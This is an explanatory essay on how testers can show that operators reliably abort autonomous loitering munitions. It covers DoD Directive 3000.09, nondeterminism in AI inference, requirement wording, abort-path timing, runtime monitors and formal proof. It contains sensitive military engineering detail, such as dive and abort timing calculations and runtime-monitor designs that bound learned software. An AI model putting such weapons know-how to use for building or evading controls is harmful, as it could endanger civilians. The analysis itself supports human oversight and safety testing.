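# Testing whether operators can override or abort weapons whose behaviour varies between runs

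## Override functions, operational testing and weapons that vary between runs

An override is any action by which an operator changes or stops what an activated weapon is doing. Guided missiles, drones and loitering munitions stay in the air for seconds, minutes or hours, and in that time civilians may enter the target area or the target may turn out to be something else. Armed forces want to be able to stop such weapons, and they want evidence that they can before fielding them. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires testers to evaluate, among other qualities, whether a system is "governable". This includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

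Testers have usually shown that an override function works by using it many times and counting failures. The results are harder to interpret when the weapon is non-deterministic, meaning it can give different outputs when the same test is repeated.

The example throughout is an invented loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles an area, finds a target and dives into it. Its operator watches the video over a radio link and can call off the attack. A component trained on images proposes targets and keeps the chosen one in view during the dive. Real weapons come close to this. On the product page *Switchblade 600 Block 2*, the American manufacturer AeroVironment advertises a munition that detects and classifies people, vehicles, aircraft and ships by itself and has a "wave-off/re-attack" capability.

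### What an override does at each stage of an attack

During the search, the operator can move the search area or end the flight. Nothing is in danger yet, and if a command fails there is usually time to resend it. Ending the flight can still mean an explosion. According to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, the smaller Switchblade 300 loiters for about 20 minutes, and the operator can destroy it in the air if it finds no target before the battery runs out.

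An override at the target selection stage rejects a target. An operator who must designate each target can reject one by doing nothing, but if the weapon selects targets itself, the attack goes ahead unless the operator notices a bad choice and acts to stop it.

An override during the approach is an abort, which ends the attack before it causes harm. This is the stage most people have in mind when they talk about calling off a strike. The typical reason, given in the naval magazine Seapower, is that the operator spots non-combatants too close to the target.

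Release means different things for different weapons. A pilot who has not yet dropped a bomb can keep it. Once the bomb has left the aircraft, an abort is possible only if it can still receive commands and steer, which an unguided bomb cannot. A loitering munition has already left its launcher before it attacks, so the nearest equivalent to release is the moment when its warhead arms or its dive begins. An abort might then pull the munition up, disarm the warhead, or both, and these two actions use different parts.

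An abort command sent too close to impact cannot prevent the strike. AeroVironment announced in *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (ASDNews, 2020) that operators can cancel an attack "within seconds of impact" and then re-engage on command. The number of seconds matters because, at the 185 km/h sprint speed that AeroVironment lists for the Switchblade 600 Block 2, a munition covers about 51 metres each second. If an abort command takes half a second to arrive and take effect, and pulling up takes two more seconds, the last useful moment, meaning the latest time at which the command can still prevent the strike, is 2.5 seconds before impact, when the munition is nearly 130 metres from the target.

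People often use "abort" loosely for three other actions. Switching the weapon off cuts its power or its software, but a munition that loses power in a dive will still come down, quite possibly on the target. Diverting sends the weapon elsewhere, so the attack may continue and hit someone else. Handing back control gives the steering to a person, who must then work out what is happening, and the munition keeps its course until that person acts. Any of the three can be the right override in some situations, but a successful test of the off switch does not show that the operator can abort.

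### Developmental testing, operational testing and the habit of counting

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks a product against its specification, from validation, which checks that it does what its users need. If the specification allows the munition two seconds to pull up, testers verify it by measuring whether it pulls up within that time, and validate it by checking whether two seconds is short enough to avoid hitting someone who steps out of a doorway.

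Developmental testing is done during design to find faults and check specifications, often on single parts or in simulation. Operational testing puts the complete weapon in the hands of typical users under realistic conditions, before the armed forces field it. The U.S. Code describes operational testing in similar terms, as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for use by typical military users. A civilian director, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent, oversees it. Under another section of the Code, the director also decides how many articles of a new system the Department of Defense buys for operational testing in major programmes. For a munition that destroys itself when it succeeds, that number limits how many live attacks testers can stage.

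Developmental testing has traditionally come before operational testing, but this sequence is loosening. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the two as overlapping in one continuum that continues after fielding. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) that the department regards modernised testing as crucial to getting weapons to troops faster. Outsiders can also see less of the results, because the director's office has taken all its public reports off its website, as *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that the annual reports help get critical deficiencies fixed.

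Testers can assess release and abort functions by counting failures, because each attempt either works or doesn't. Nobody can calculate from a drawing how often a connector will corrode, a relay will stick or a radio signal will fade, so testers operate the function many times and use the share of failures to estimate the failure rate in service. This method assumes that the trials resemble one another and resemble actual use. That is a fair assumption for a relay, because the next one off the production line fails for much the same reasons and works the same way whatever is in front of the weapon's camera.

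The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats AI that follows rules written by programmers as "just software" for testing purposes, with the usual difficulties of testing software. Components that learn their behaviour from data pose different testing problems, and their behaviour varies for more than one reason.

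### Why two runs of the same test can differ

The most familiar cause of variation between runs lies outside the weapon. Light, wind, dust and traffic change between flights, and electronic noise makes two camera frames of a motionless scene slightly different. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems lists weather, terrain, vehicles, pedestrians, wildlife and radio traffic among the conditions that vary, and puts the number of possible combinations in the billions to trillions. It also warns that repeating a test under identical conditions yields some data on variability but very little on how the weapon behaves in other conditions.

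Some programs use random numbers on purpose. A route planner may do so to keep the enemy from predicting the flight path, and a language model does so when it picks each next word at random, with likelier words picked more often. This kind of variation is the easiest to remove, because computers normally generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed produces the same numbers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced a seed for each request in SGLang, a program for running language models, as part of a mode that makes outputs repeatable. The mode slowed the program by about 34% on average, which may be too much for a munition with two seconds to spare.

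Turning off a system's random choices does not always make it repeatable, because the result of computer arithmetic can depend on the order of the operations. Computers store most fractional numbers to a limited number of digits. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports a clean measurement of the effect. Researchers gave a large language model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They set its temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero, so that the model should always choose the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). They got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times.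 All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The researchers traced the cause to other people's requests. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is, and batch size changes the order of the additions. Given exactly the same set of requests, the server produces exactly the same answers, but a single user cannot see or control the rest of the batch. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 answers came out the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors also change a model's answers, because small rounding differences early on lead to different chains of reasoning.

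A loitering munition's image recogniser does arithmetic similar to a language model's. A processor that handles more objects at once over a crowded street than over a field could therefore plausibly show the same effect, even though the munition processes images rather than text and does not share its computer with other users. Testers would have to measure on the weapon's own hardware whether this would ever change the outcome of an abort.

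A system's behaviour can also depend on what earlier events have left in its memory. In February 1991 a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track and intercept an incoming Scud missile. The GAO found in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) that a software fault had made the tracking calculation less accurate the longer the system ran, and this battery had run for over 100 hours. GAO's full report, *Patriot Missile Software Problem*, explains that the radar predicted where the Scud would appear next from its speed and the time of the last detection, and that the stored time grew with every hour of operation. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* repeats the published clock errors of 0.0275 seconds after eight hours and 0.3433 seconds after 100. The fault was deterministic, but testers who restarted the battery before each trial would have seen it work every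 time. If they had run it for varying periods without recording them, the failures would have looked random.

The last two causes belong to learning components. Training usually involves chance, in the order of the examples for instance, and the Department of Defense tells operational testers to allow for the fact that the same training inputs can produce different models. Two versions of the munition's recogniser could have equal scores and fail on different pictures. Freezing a model before use stops its learned parameters from changing, but the results of the tests still belong to that version. (The manual leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and generative AI until test procedures for them mature.)

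A weapon that keeps learning in the field is no longer quite the same as the version that passed testing. The Department of Defense calls test results for such systems "only a snapshot", though it adds that these systems are not yet widespread. Its example is a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches, learns to avoid brown surfaces, and then has to cross brown ground. Such a system can also lose most of its original training as it adapts.

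### What chance does and does not spoil

Statistical methods can handle variation that is due only to chance. Suppose that a random element in the munition's software makes it miss one abort in 50, with the same odds on every flight. Testers cannot predict which flight will go wrong, but in 200 trials they should expect about four failures, and they will count between one and eight about 96% of the time. The same calculation applies whether the failures come from a sticking relay or a random number generator.

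Repeated trials can mislead when the probability of failure itself changes. The eight answers in 1,000 that said "New York City" give a failure rate of 0.8% for one pattern of traffic on one server, and the rate might be different on a busier day. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook gives several reasons why AI is difficult to test, and repeated trials handle unpredictable output best. Sensitivity to small changes in input and dependence on the training data are more serious problems, because they make it unsafe to assume that a result from the test range will hold anywhere else.

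### Two questions

The discussion so far covers whether the weapon obeys an override command. Testers must also check whether a person can give the command in time. An accident in 2013 involved both issues.

On 16 November 2013 the US Navy flew a 13-foot target drone straight at the cruiser USS Chancellorsville, off California, to test the ship's defences. The control team on shore ordered the drone to turn away, but it flew on. People on the ship raised no "rogue drone" alert and did not act on their own weapons system's recommendation to fire. The drone hit the hull, started a fire and left two sailors with minor burns. The Navy's investigation, summarised in NBC 7 San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship*, found that equipment malfunction was the main cause; USNI News (2014) published the report, dated 28 March 2014. The control system had failed or performed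 incorrectly several times that day, and the shore team went ahead without telling the ship. Admiral Harry Harris, commander of the Pacific Fleet, wrote that nearly everyone involved had thought a collision extremely unlikely, and that this "false confidence" slowed them in recognising the problem and acting on it.

The answers to the two questions multiply:

P(attack stopped) = P(command given in time) × P(weapon stops, given a timely command)

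As an invented example, if the operator sends an abort command in time in 90% of the attacks that should be stopped, and the munition responds to 99% of those commands, about 89 of every 100 such attacks will stop. Ten of the eleven failures happen because no command came in time, and a test that only counts how often the munition responds to a command would miss them.

The two probabilities also depend on the operator and the weapon together. An operator who has watched a weapon behave the same way a hundred times can easily recognise a fault. If the weapon takes a slightly different path on every flight, the operator needs longer to tell a fault from ordinary variation, and may have only a few seconds before it is too late to intervene. The Department of Defense therefore has operational testers assess how well users can predict what a system will do, and whether they can recognise and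 react to unexpected behaviour.

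## Turning the rules on human override into a testable requirement

The main US policy on human control of autonomous weapons is DoD Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense first issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and a rewritten version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Its wording is general, so a tester has to turn it into a requirement that a weapon can pass or fail.

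### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The department sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further operator action. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". Operators must have this ability even when the weapon has failed.

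The loitering munition is semi-autonomous if its operator picks each target from those the image recogniser proposes. If it also has a mode in which it picks a target itself and dives unless someone calls it off, it counts as autonomous, and as operator-supervised because someone can call it off.

The department does not require every weapon to have an abort function. Its semi-autonomous category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target by themselves after launch. Its autonomous category includes operator-supervised weapons but "is not limited to" them, so a military service could propose an autonomous weapon that nobody can stop during an attack. The closest thing to a general requirement is the "governable" principle, which applies to any weapon that uses AI. But the principle sets no deadline for disengaging or deactivating the weapon, so a service might claim to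 meet it by being able to ground all its munitions the day after a bad strike.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless the Deputy Secretary waives the requirement for urgent military need. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other equipment are exempt. Because the definition of "operator-supervised" refers to what a weapon is designed to do, a weapon could qualify for the exemption with an override that nobody has yet tested, although it must still go through testing before fielding. The loitering munition attacks rather than defends, so its autonomous mode would need both approvals.

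The directive also covers stopping without an operator's command. A weapon must complete its attack within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. Because this stop is automatic rather than an override, it needs its own test. The rule does not require a munition to stop if it loses its radio link during a dive but is still within its permitted time and area, unless the commander has made a working link one of the limits.

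Finally, the controls must show the weapon's status and give trained operators "clear procedures" to activate and deactivate its functions. Deactivating a function might not end an attack. For example, if an operator turns off the image recogniser during the dive, the munition might keep flying towards the last position it stored.

### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required testing, training and doctrine to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated and stopped when they could not finish an attack as intended. The 2023 version requires the same measures to "provide sufficient confidence" of this. The new wording is closer to what testing can achieve, because no number of successful aborts can guarantee the next one. But the directive sets no numerical threshold for "sufficient", so officials who want to field a weapon can call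 almost any result sufficient. In the 2023 section on testing, the stated purpose is still to "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised a different change, from "shall" to "will", arguing that "shall" indicates a legal obligation. The department kept "must" for the senior approvals. The organisation also objected that neither version defines an "appropriate level" of human judgment over the use of force or specifies who decides. That phrase is unlikely to become more precise soon. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the phrase has been central to the US position in United Nations talks and that changing it would have been very significant.

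The directive sets no failure rate, time limit or confidence level for an override. There is a reasonable case for leaving them out, because the same policy covers a gun that defends a ship from missiles and a munition that hunts vehicles in a town, and a single figure would be too strict for one or too loose for the other. The department instead asks for a standard of testing that matches the potential consequences of an unintended attack.

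Someone still has to choose the numbers, and the department gives part of this job to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, who oversees the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy. The Under Secretary also oversees the writing of "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI, and works with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer on requirements that put the AI principles into practice. An abort may depend on both kinds of part, such as a radio and a learned tracker. A munition could meet a separate requirement for each part and its aborts could still fail too often, so it needs one requirement that covers the whole abort, from the operator's control to the end of the attack.

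### Which rules apply at the end of 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Secretary of War to issue the update within 90 days, by 3 September, and ordered a review every year after that. ("Department of War" has been a secondary name for the Department of Defense since an executive order of September 2025.) Anyone writing a requirement now should check the department's directives website for the current version before relying on the 2023 wording.

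Yearly reviews also mean the directive's wording can change several times while a weapon is in development. If a contract only requires compliance with the directive, the standard may change for both the builder and the tester. Numbers written into the contract stay the same until the parties change them.

The memorandum sets no figures for an override either. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", which could mean an abort within one second or a software update a month later. The categories may also change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued in July that the definitions need an update, at a time when "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning. A requirement is safer if it describes what happens after the operator presses a control, since that does not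 depend on the weapon's category.

Congress may add its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal year 2027 defence bill on 10 June. The draft would require the weapons it covers to allow supervision by human operators and include methods for intervention or termination. They would also need fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, adequate monitoring data for the people in charge, and records of how they selected targets. The department would have to keep a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

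The draft would go further than the 2023 directive by ruling out autonomous weapons that have no means of intervention, but it would not specify how well those means must work. A termination method that succeeds half the time would still count, and manual control is of little use to an operator with one second left. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* similarly notes that the bill requires human judgment without describing it in detail. The repository might be the most useful part for testers, since records of late or failed aborts would show which conditions to include in the next test.

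The committee's wording is binding only if it is in the act that both chambers pass and the President signs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill text dated 8 December, includes a section on the deputy directors of operational testing and the availability of annual reports. The testing office has taken reports of this kind off its website. A reviewer should consult the enacted text rather than the June draft for the rules on intervention and termination.

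Testers also have to check whether the Department of Defense's manual on operational testing, DoDM 5000.101, covers their weapon. The department wrote it mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and it excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI for now. The manual covers the munition's image recogniser, which was trained on labelled pictures. It would not cover a flight controller that had learned to pull out of dives by trial and error, though that controller might well determine whether an abort succeeds. The manual does not specify how to treat a weapon that contains both. The directive still applies to such a weapon, since it has no similar exception, but the testers have less guidance.

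Where the manual applies, the measures it gives testers include how quickly a system responds to its user and how often it performs unintended tasks, but it sets no pass mark for either.

British policy is similarly flexible. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It accepted either real-time supervision or control through limits that people set beforehand, and a weapon controlled through preset limits might have no abort. JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, covers how its staff should put the statement's ethical principles into practice.

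Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, a growing number of states and non-governmental organisations want autonomous weapons regulated or banned. The 2025 working draft of the treaty's expert group used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the group was due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Diplomats can agree on such a phrase partly because it lets each state decide what it means for a given weapon, but somebody has to make that decision before a tester can use the phrase.

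### A requirement for the loitering munition

A buyer of the munition could write the following.

> When a trained operator commands an abort at least 1 second before impact, the munition shall not strike, shall not attack again without a new order, and shall reach a safe end state. It shall do so in at least 99% of cases over the stated operational profile. The testers shall show this with 95% confidence.

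The operational profile lists the conditions in which the weapon will be used and how often each occurs. All the figures are invented, and a real buyer might choose stricter or looser ones. Each figure specifies something that the wording of the 2023 directive leaves open.

| Wording in the directive | What it leaves open | In the munition's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" | How late the command may come, and how much damage is acceptable | 1 second before impact; no strike |
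| "intervene and terminate engagements" | Whether the weapon may attack again | No new attack without a new order |
| "sufficient confidence" | How often the abort must work, and how sure the testers must be | 99% of cases; 95% confidence |
| "realistic operational environments" | Which conditions, and how often each occurs | A stated operational profile |

The clock for the one-second limit starts when the operator presses the abort control. If it started when the munition received the command, a command lost in radio transmission would never start the clock, and the builder could argue that the attack did not count as a trial.

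A successful abort prevents the impact, so testers have to calculate when it would have happened. They can use tracking equipment on the test range to measure the munition's distance from the target and its closing speed when the operator presses abort. The munition's own estimate is a poor substitute, because a fault in its tracker could distort both the attack and the estimated time to impact.

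The limit should reflect what the weapon's users need rather than what the builder can easily deliver. That need depends on factors such as how late in a dive a civilian might appear. The munition in the earlier example would fail this requirement because its last useful moment for an abort is 2.5 seconds before impact. Its builder would have to make it respond faster to an abort command, or the buyer would have to accept a limit of 2.5 seconds and the strikes that operators could have stopped under the shorter one.

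The words "at least" also allow a command sent 20 seconds before impact, which is much easier to carry out. Suppose that 80% of test commands come early and always work, while the other 20% come in the last two seconds and work 95% of the time. The overall success rate is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 95% = 99%. The munition meets the requirement even though one late abort in 20 fails, and late aborts are the ones the buyer set the limit for. The profile therefore has to state how the commands are spread over time.

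**The 99%** is the munition's true success rate in use, which testers can only estimate. A buyer can judge whether it is high enough by working out how many failures it allows. If operators call off 500 attacks a year in time, about five will go ahead anyway. The figure covers only the weapon's response to a timely command. How often operators manage to give one needs a separate requirement.

A "case" is one attack in which the operator commands an abort, however many times they press the control. Timing starts at the first press. Without this definition, if the munition failed to respond to one press but responded to two others in the same attack, a builder could count two successes and one failure, even if the munition responded too late to prevent the strike.

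The requirement specifies 95% confidence because a weapon can do well in a test by luck. If it asked only for success in 99% of trials, a munition with a true failure rate of 3%, three times the permitted rate, would have about a 19% chance of passing a test of 100 trials. At 95% confidence, the test has to be hard enough that a munition with a true failure rate above 1% would pass no more than 5% of the time. Without a confidence level, the builder would benefit from running fewer trials, since a bad weapon is more likely to get through a few without a failure than through many.

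If a requirement specifies "representative conditions", the builder can test on a clear day over open desert. The munition's buyer could instead attach an operational profile like the one in this table.

| Condition | Share of aborted attacks |
|---|---|
| Command 1–2 seconds before impact | 40% |
| Command 2–5 seconds before impact | 35% |
| Command more than 5 seconds before impact | 25% |
| Clear radio link | 70% |
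| Link weakened by distance, hills or buildings | 20% |
| Jammed link | 10% |
| Open country | 50% |
| Villages | 30% |
| Dense town | 20% |

The shares for timing, radio link and surroundings each add up to 100%. The table should also show which conditions occur together, because a weak link is more likely in a town than in open country. For the frequencies, a buyer might start from existing defence planning scenarios, which the department's manual suggests as a basis for independent test data.

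The buyer and builder have to decide how to handle jammed attacks. If the jamming blocks every command and the munition carries on regardless, it fails in 10% of cases and cannot reach 99%, however well it performs in the others. The builder could make the munition break off whenever it loses the link, but then an enemy could protect a target by jamming the radio. The buyer could leave jamming out of the profile, but this would be hard to reconcile with the directive, which lists jamming among the causes of failure. If the buyer excludes jamming anyway, the requirement should state that the 99% does not apply when the link is jammed, so that commanders know.

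The White House memorandum defines robustness to include performance outside the intended operating conditions, and a test confined to the profile gives no evidence of that. Testers can add trials outside the profile but should report those results separately. Combining them with the other results would change the success rate even though no one knows how often such conditions occur.

### What counts as a successful abort

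"No strike" has to cover impact as well as explosion. A disarmed munition that hits someone at 185 km/h can still kill, so the buyer could require that the warhead does not explode and the munition does not come down within 100 metres of the target. Flying low over the target would count as a success.

Testers should score an abort as failed whenever the munition ignores the command, even if it then misses its target. Suppose the munition misses 30% of its targets when nobody interferes, and its abort function fails 1.4% of the time. Only 70% of those failures end in a strike, which is 0.98% of the attacks that testers try to abort. If testers counted only strikes, the munition would appear to meet the 99% requirement, even though its abort function works only 98.6% of the time. Testers therefore need to use the recorded flight path and the state of the warhead to determine whether the munition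 broke off the attack in response to the command.

Under the requirement, the munition may not attack the same target or any other until the operator gives a new order. This matters because the image recogniser keeps working after the munition pulls up. The target is probably still in view, and a munition in its autonomous mode could select it again a few seconds later. AeroVironment advertises its "wave-off/re-attack" capability as a benefit, and it is one if the operator decides on the second attack. Testers have to keep recording until the end of the flight, or at least for a period set by the buyer, because a trial that ended as soon as the munition climbed away would count as an abort even if the munition attacked 30 seconds later.

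A safe end state could mean that the munition circles with its warhead disarmed and responds to further commands, or that it lands or destroys itself in an area known to be empty. The buyer has to list the acceptable outcomes and set a time limit for reaching one, since a munition low on battery may not be able to circle for long. The operator's screen should show which outcome has occurred, in keeping with the directive's requirement for feedback on system status. An operator who cannot tell whether an abort has worked may waste time sending it again, or wrongly assume that people near the target are safe.

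### Weapons that meet the requirement and are still unacceptable

A munition that pulled out of every dive would pass every abort test but be useless. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", not as avoiding all risk by never attacking. The buyer therefore needs a second requirement, such as that the munition completes at least 90% of the attacks that nobody calls off. Testers should mix these attacks with the aborted ones and make sure that neither the munition nor its software receives any sign of which kind is coming.

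Rare faults are harder to deal with, because a munition can meet the requirement even if one of them disables the abort function. Suppose that the munition's main computer freezes in one attack in 200 and that the abort function runs on the same computer. If the abort otherwise fails 0.4% of the time, the total failure rate is about 0.9%, which is low enough to pass. Yet the operator can never stop the munition after a freeze, and the definition of an operator-supervised weapon specifically includes stopping it after a system failure. The buyer can address this by listing the faults that matter, such as a frozen computer, a lost satellite position or a dead camera, and requiring the abort to work in at least 99% of cases with each of them present. Testers would have to cause these faults deliberately, because waiting for them to occur by chance would take far too many flights.

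The requirement must also specify who can send the command. An enemy who learned to imitate the abort signal could turn away every attack, and the directive requires protection against interference by unauthorised parties. The June memorandum adds that no company may be able to disable, without the government's knowledge and approval, an AI system that troops depend on, so a builder could not keep a secret abort. Checking the sender takes time, and the munition has to receive the command, complete the checks and break off the attack within the same second. Testers should therefore run the abort trials with all security features switched on.

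## Tracing the abort command and deciding what trials must show

The requirement covers the whole abort, so testers need to know everything a command passes through between the operator's control and the part that stops the attack. Tracing this abort path before the first trial shows which questions engineers can answer by analysis and which need flights. Whether the command has to pass through learned software is especially important.

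### From the operator's control to the fuze

When the operator presses abort, the control station registers the press and encrypts the command. It also adds a code that proves who sent the command and a counter that stops an enemy from reusing a recorded message. A radio sends the message, perhaps several times in case of interference. The munition's receiver decodes it and checks the code.

In an integrated design, the receiver passes the abort command to the mission computer, which runs the learned software. The software must process the command, drop its target, and order the flight controls to pull up and the fuze (the device that sets off the warhead) to disarm. This design needs no extra parts, and software that can recognise people and buildings might also steer around them during an abort.

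In a separate-path design, the receiver passes the command to a small dedicated circuit, the abort unit. This circuit disconnects the mission computer from the fins and the fuze, disarms the warhead, and gives control of the fins to a simple program that levels the wings and makes the weapon climb. It does this whatever the learned software is doing.

The munition described earlier needed 2.5 seconds to abort, too slow for the one-second requirement. Suppose its builder has since fitted stronger fins that let it pull out of a dive at five times the acceleration of gravity. The table gives the longest time each step can take, in milliseconds, using invented figures.

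| Step | Integrated design | Separate path |
|---|---|---|
| Control station registers the press | 30 | 30 |
| Control station encrypts the command and adds the code | 20 | 20 |
| Radio sends the message three times | 120 | 120 |
| Receiver decodes the message and checks the code | 30 | 30 |
| Mission computer or abort unit responds | 100 over a field, 500 over a crowded street | 10 |
| Fins move | 50 | 50 |
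| Total | 350 or 750 | 260 |

The fuze disarms while the fins are moving, so it adds nothing to the total.

Whether these times are short enough depends on the dive. In a 45-degree dive at 185 km/h, the munition descends about 36 metres each second, so it is 36 metres above the ground one second before impact. When it pulls out, it follows an arc of radius

r = v² / a = 51.4² / 49 ≈ 54 metres

and loses r × (1 − cos 45°), or about 16 metres, before it is level. That leaves 20 metres for all the delays, which the munition uses up in about 0.56 seconds. The separate path is well within this limit. The integrated design meets it over a field and misses it over a crowded street, where the operator is most likely to need an abort.

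Both designs share the first four steps, so an abort unit does not help if the control station freezes or the message never arrives.

### Runtime monitors and the simplex architecture

Engineers already use a similar arrangement to limit what complex software can do. A runtime monitor is a simple, separately checked component that watches the complex software and takes over when that software reaches a limit. The Department of Defense describes the technique as a deterministic "wrapper" around the software that can intervene and bring the system to a fail-safe condition.

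The simplex architecture is the classic version. A complex controller flies the munition, a simple controller that engineers trust stands by, and a monitor must switch between them while the simple controller can still recover. Suppose the munition must never hit the ground during its search, and the monitor takes 0.1 seconds to detect a dive and switch. In a 45-degree dive the munition loses about 4 metres in that time and another 16 in pulling out, so the monitor must act at a height of 20 metres or more. A steeper or faster dive requires more height. If the builder sets the limit very high to be safe, the monitor will keep interrupting normal flight. The Department of Defense calls defining such boundaries a significant challenge and warns that monitors add complexity, computing load and parts to verify.

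Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a monitor that detects unsafe behaviour by a learned component and switches to a safe alternative. The component may still behave in surprising ways. Engineers ideally prove that the switching arrangement is correct, but the proof covers only the dangers that the monitor can detect.

Aviation has a published standard for this approach. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, offers run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, which relies on evidence about how developers built and checked the software. ASTM intends it for functions that developers did not build to traditional aerospace standards, including off-the-shelf products. Run-time assurance suits learned software because nobody can trace a requirement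 such as "recognise a lorry" to particular lines of code. The builder of a weapon would still have to decide what counts as a safe response to an abort.

An operator's abort can use the same switch and simple controller as a monitor, but the monitor cannot replace the operator. If a child walks into the street during a dive, the munition's height, speed and heading may all be within their limits, so the monitor might not trigger an abort.

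A builder could also combine the two designs, so that the learned software first tries to abort carefully and the abort unit takes over if the munition has not begun to pull up. With the figures above, the abort unit could wait at most 0.3 seconds. The learned software needs 0.5 seconds over a crowded street, so the abort unit would take over where careful steering would be most useful.

### What analysis can settle

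A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure, such as "the abort does not work", and branches back through the faults that could cause it. Some faults are enough on their own, while others cause the failure only in combination. Suppose the munition has two abort receivers, each of which fails in one flight in 200, and it needs only one of them. If they fail independently, both fail in one flight in 40,000. But if both run on one battery that fails in one flight in 1,000, the probability of losing both is

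0.001 + 0.999 × 0.005² ≈ 0.00102

which is about 40 times as high. The tree shows the builder that a second battery would do far more good than a third receiver.

In the integrated design, one branch of the tree is "the learned software does not respond", and engineers have no good way to calculate its probability. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) notes that typically no formal theory guarantees how modern machine-learning models behave. A separate path removes this branch, as long as the learned software cannot block the abort unit.

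Analysis can also establish the longest possible delay in the abort unit, because its program is short and goes through nearly the same steps every time. The mission computer's delay may depend on how many objects are in view and what else it is processing. Engineers can measure that delay over many scenes, but it might be longer in the next one.

Formal proof gives the strongest assurance. It shows mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, and a second program, the proof checker, verifies each step. For the abort unit, the property might be that after a valid abort command it does not reconnect the mission computer to the fuze until it receives a valid new order. Testers could send millions of message sequences without finding one that breaks this rule, whereas a proof would show that no sequence it covers can break it.

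The amount of work involved used to be a good reason not to do this. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI is reducing that work. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer reported that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps by itself but still needed an expert to guide it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that it does not matter if an AI model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof. If verification becomes far cheaper, Kleppmann expects that developers will be able to afford it for much more software, and that AI-generated code with a proof will be preferable to handwritten code.

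An abort unit needs only a small program, so a builder would now find it hard to argue that a proof costs too much. But a proof establishes only the stated property, under the stated assumptions. A proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error, for example, might hold only if the program runs as a single thread and the input stays below a set size. A proof that the abort unit sends a disarm signal does not show that the wire to the fuze is intact, or that disarming the warhead is enough to protect the people below.

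The learned software is much harder to prove correct, since nobody can write a formula defining what a civilian looks like. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) similarly argues that formal methods have had limited impact on autonomous systems in part because these systems often work in surroundings that are partly unknown and change unpredictably. An abort unit that only disarms a warhead and climbs needs to know much less about its surroundings, though it could still hit a hillside as it climbs.

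### What only trials can show

Analysis of a separate abort path assumes that the path is independent of the rest of the munition, so the first parts to test are those the two share.

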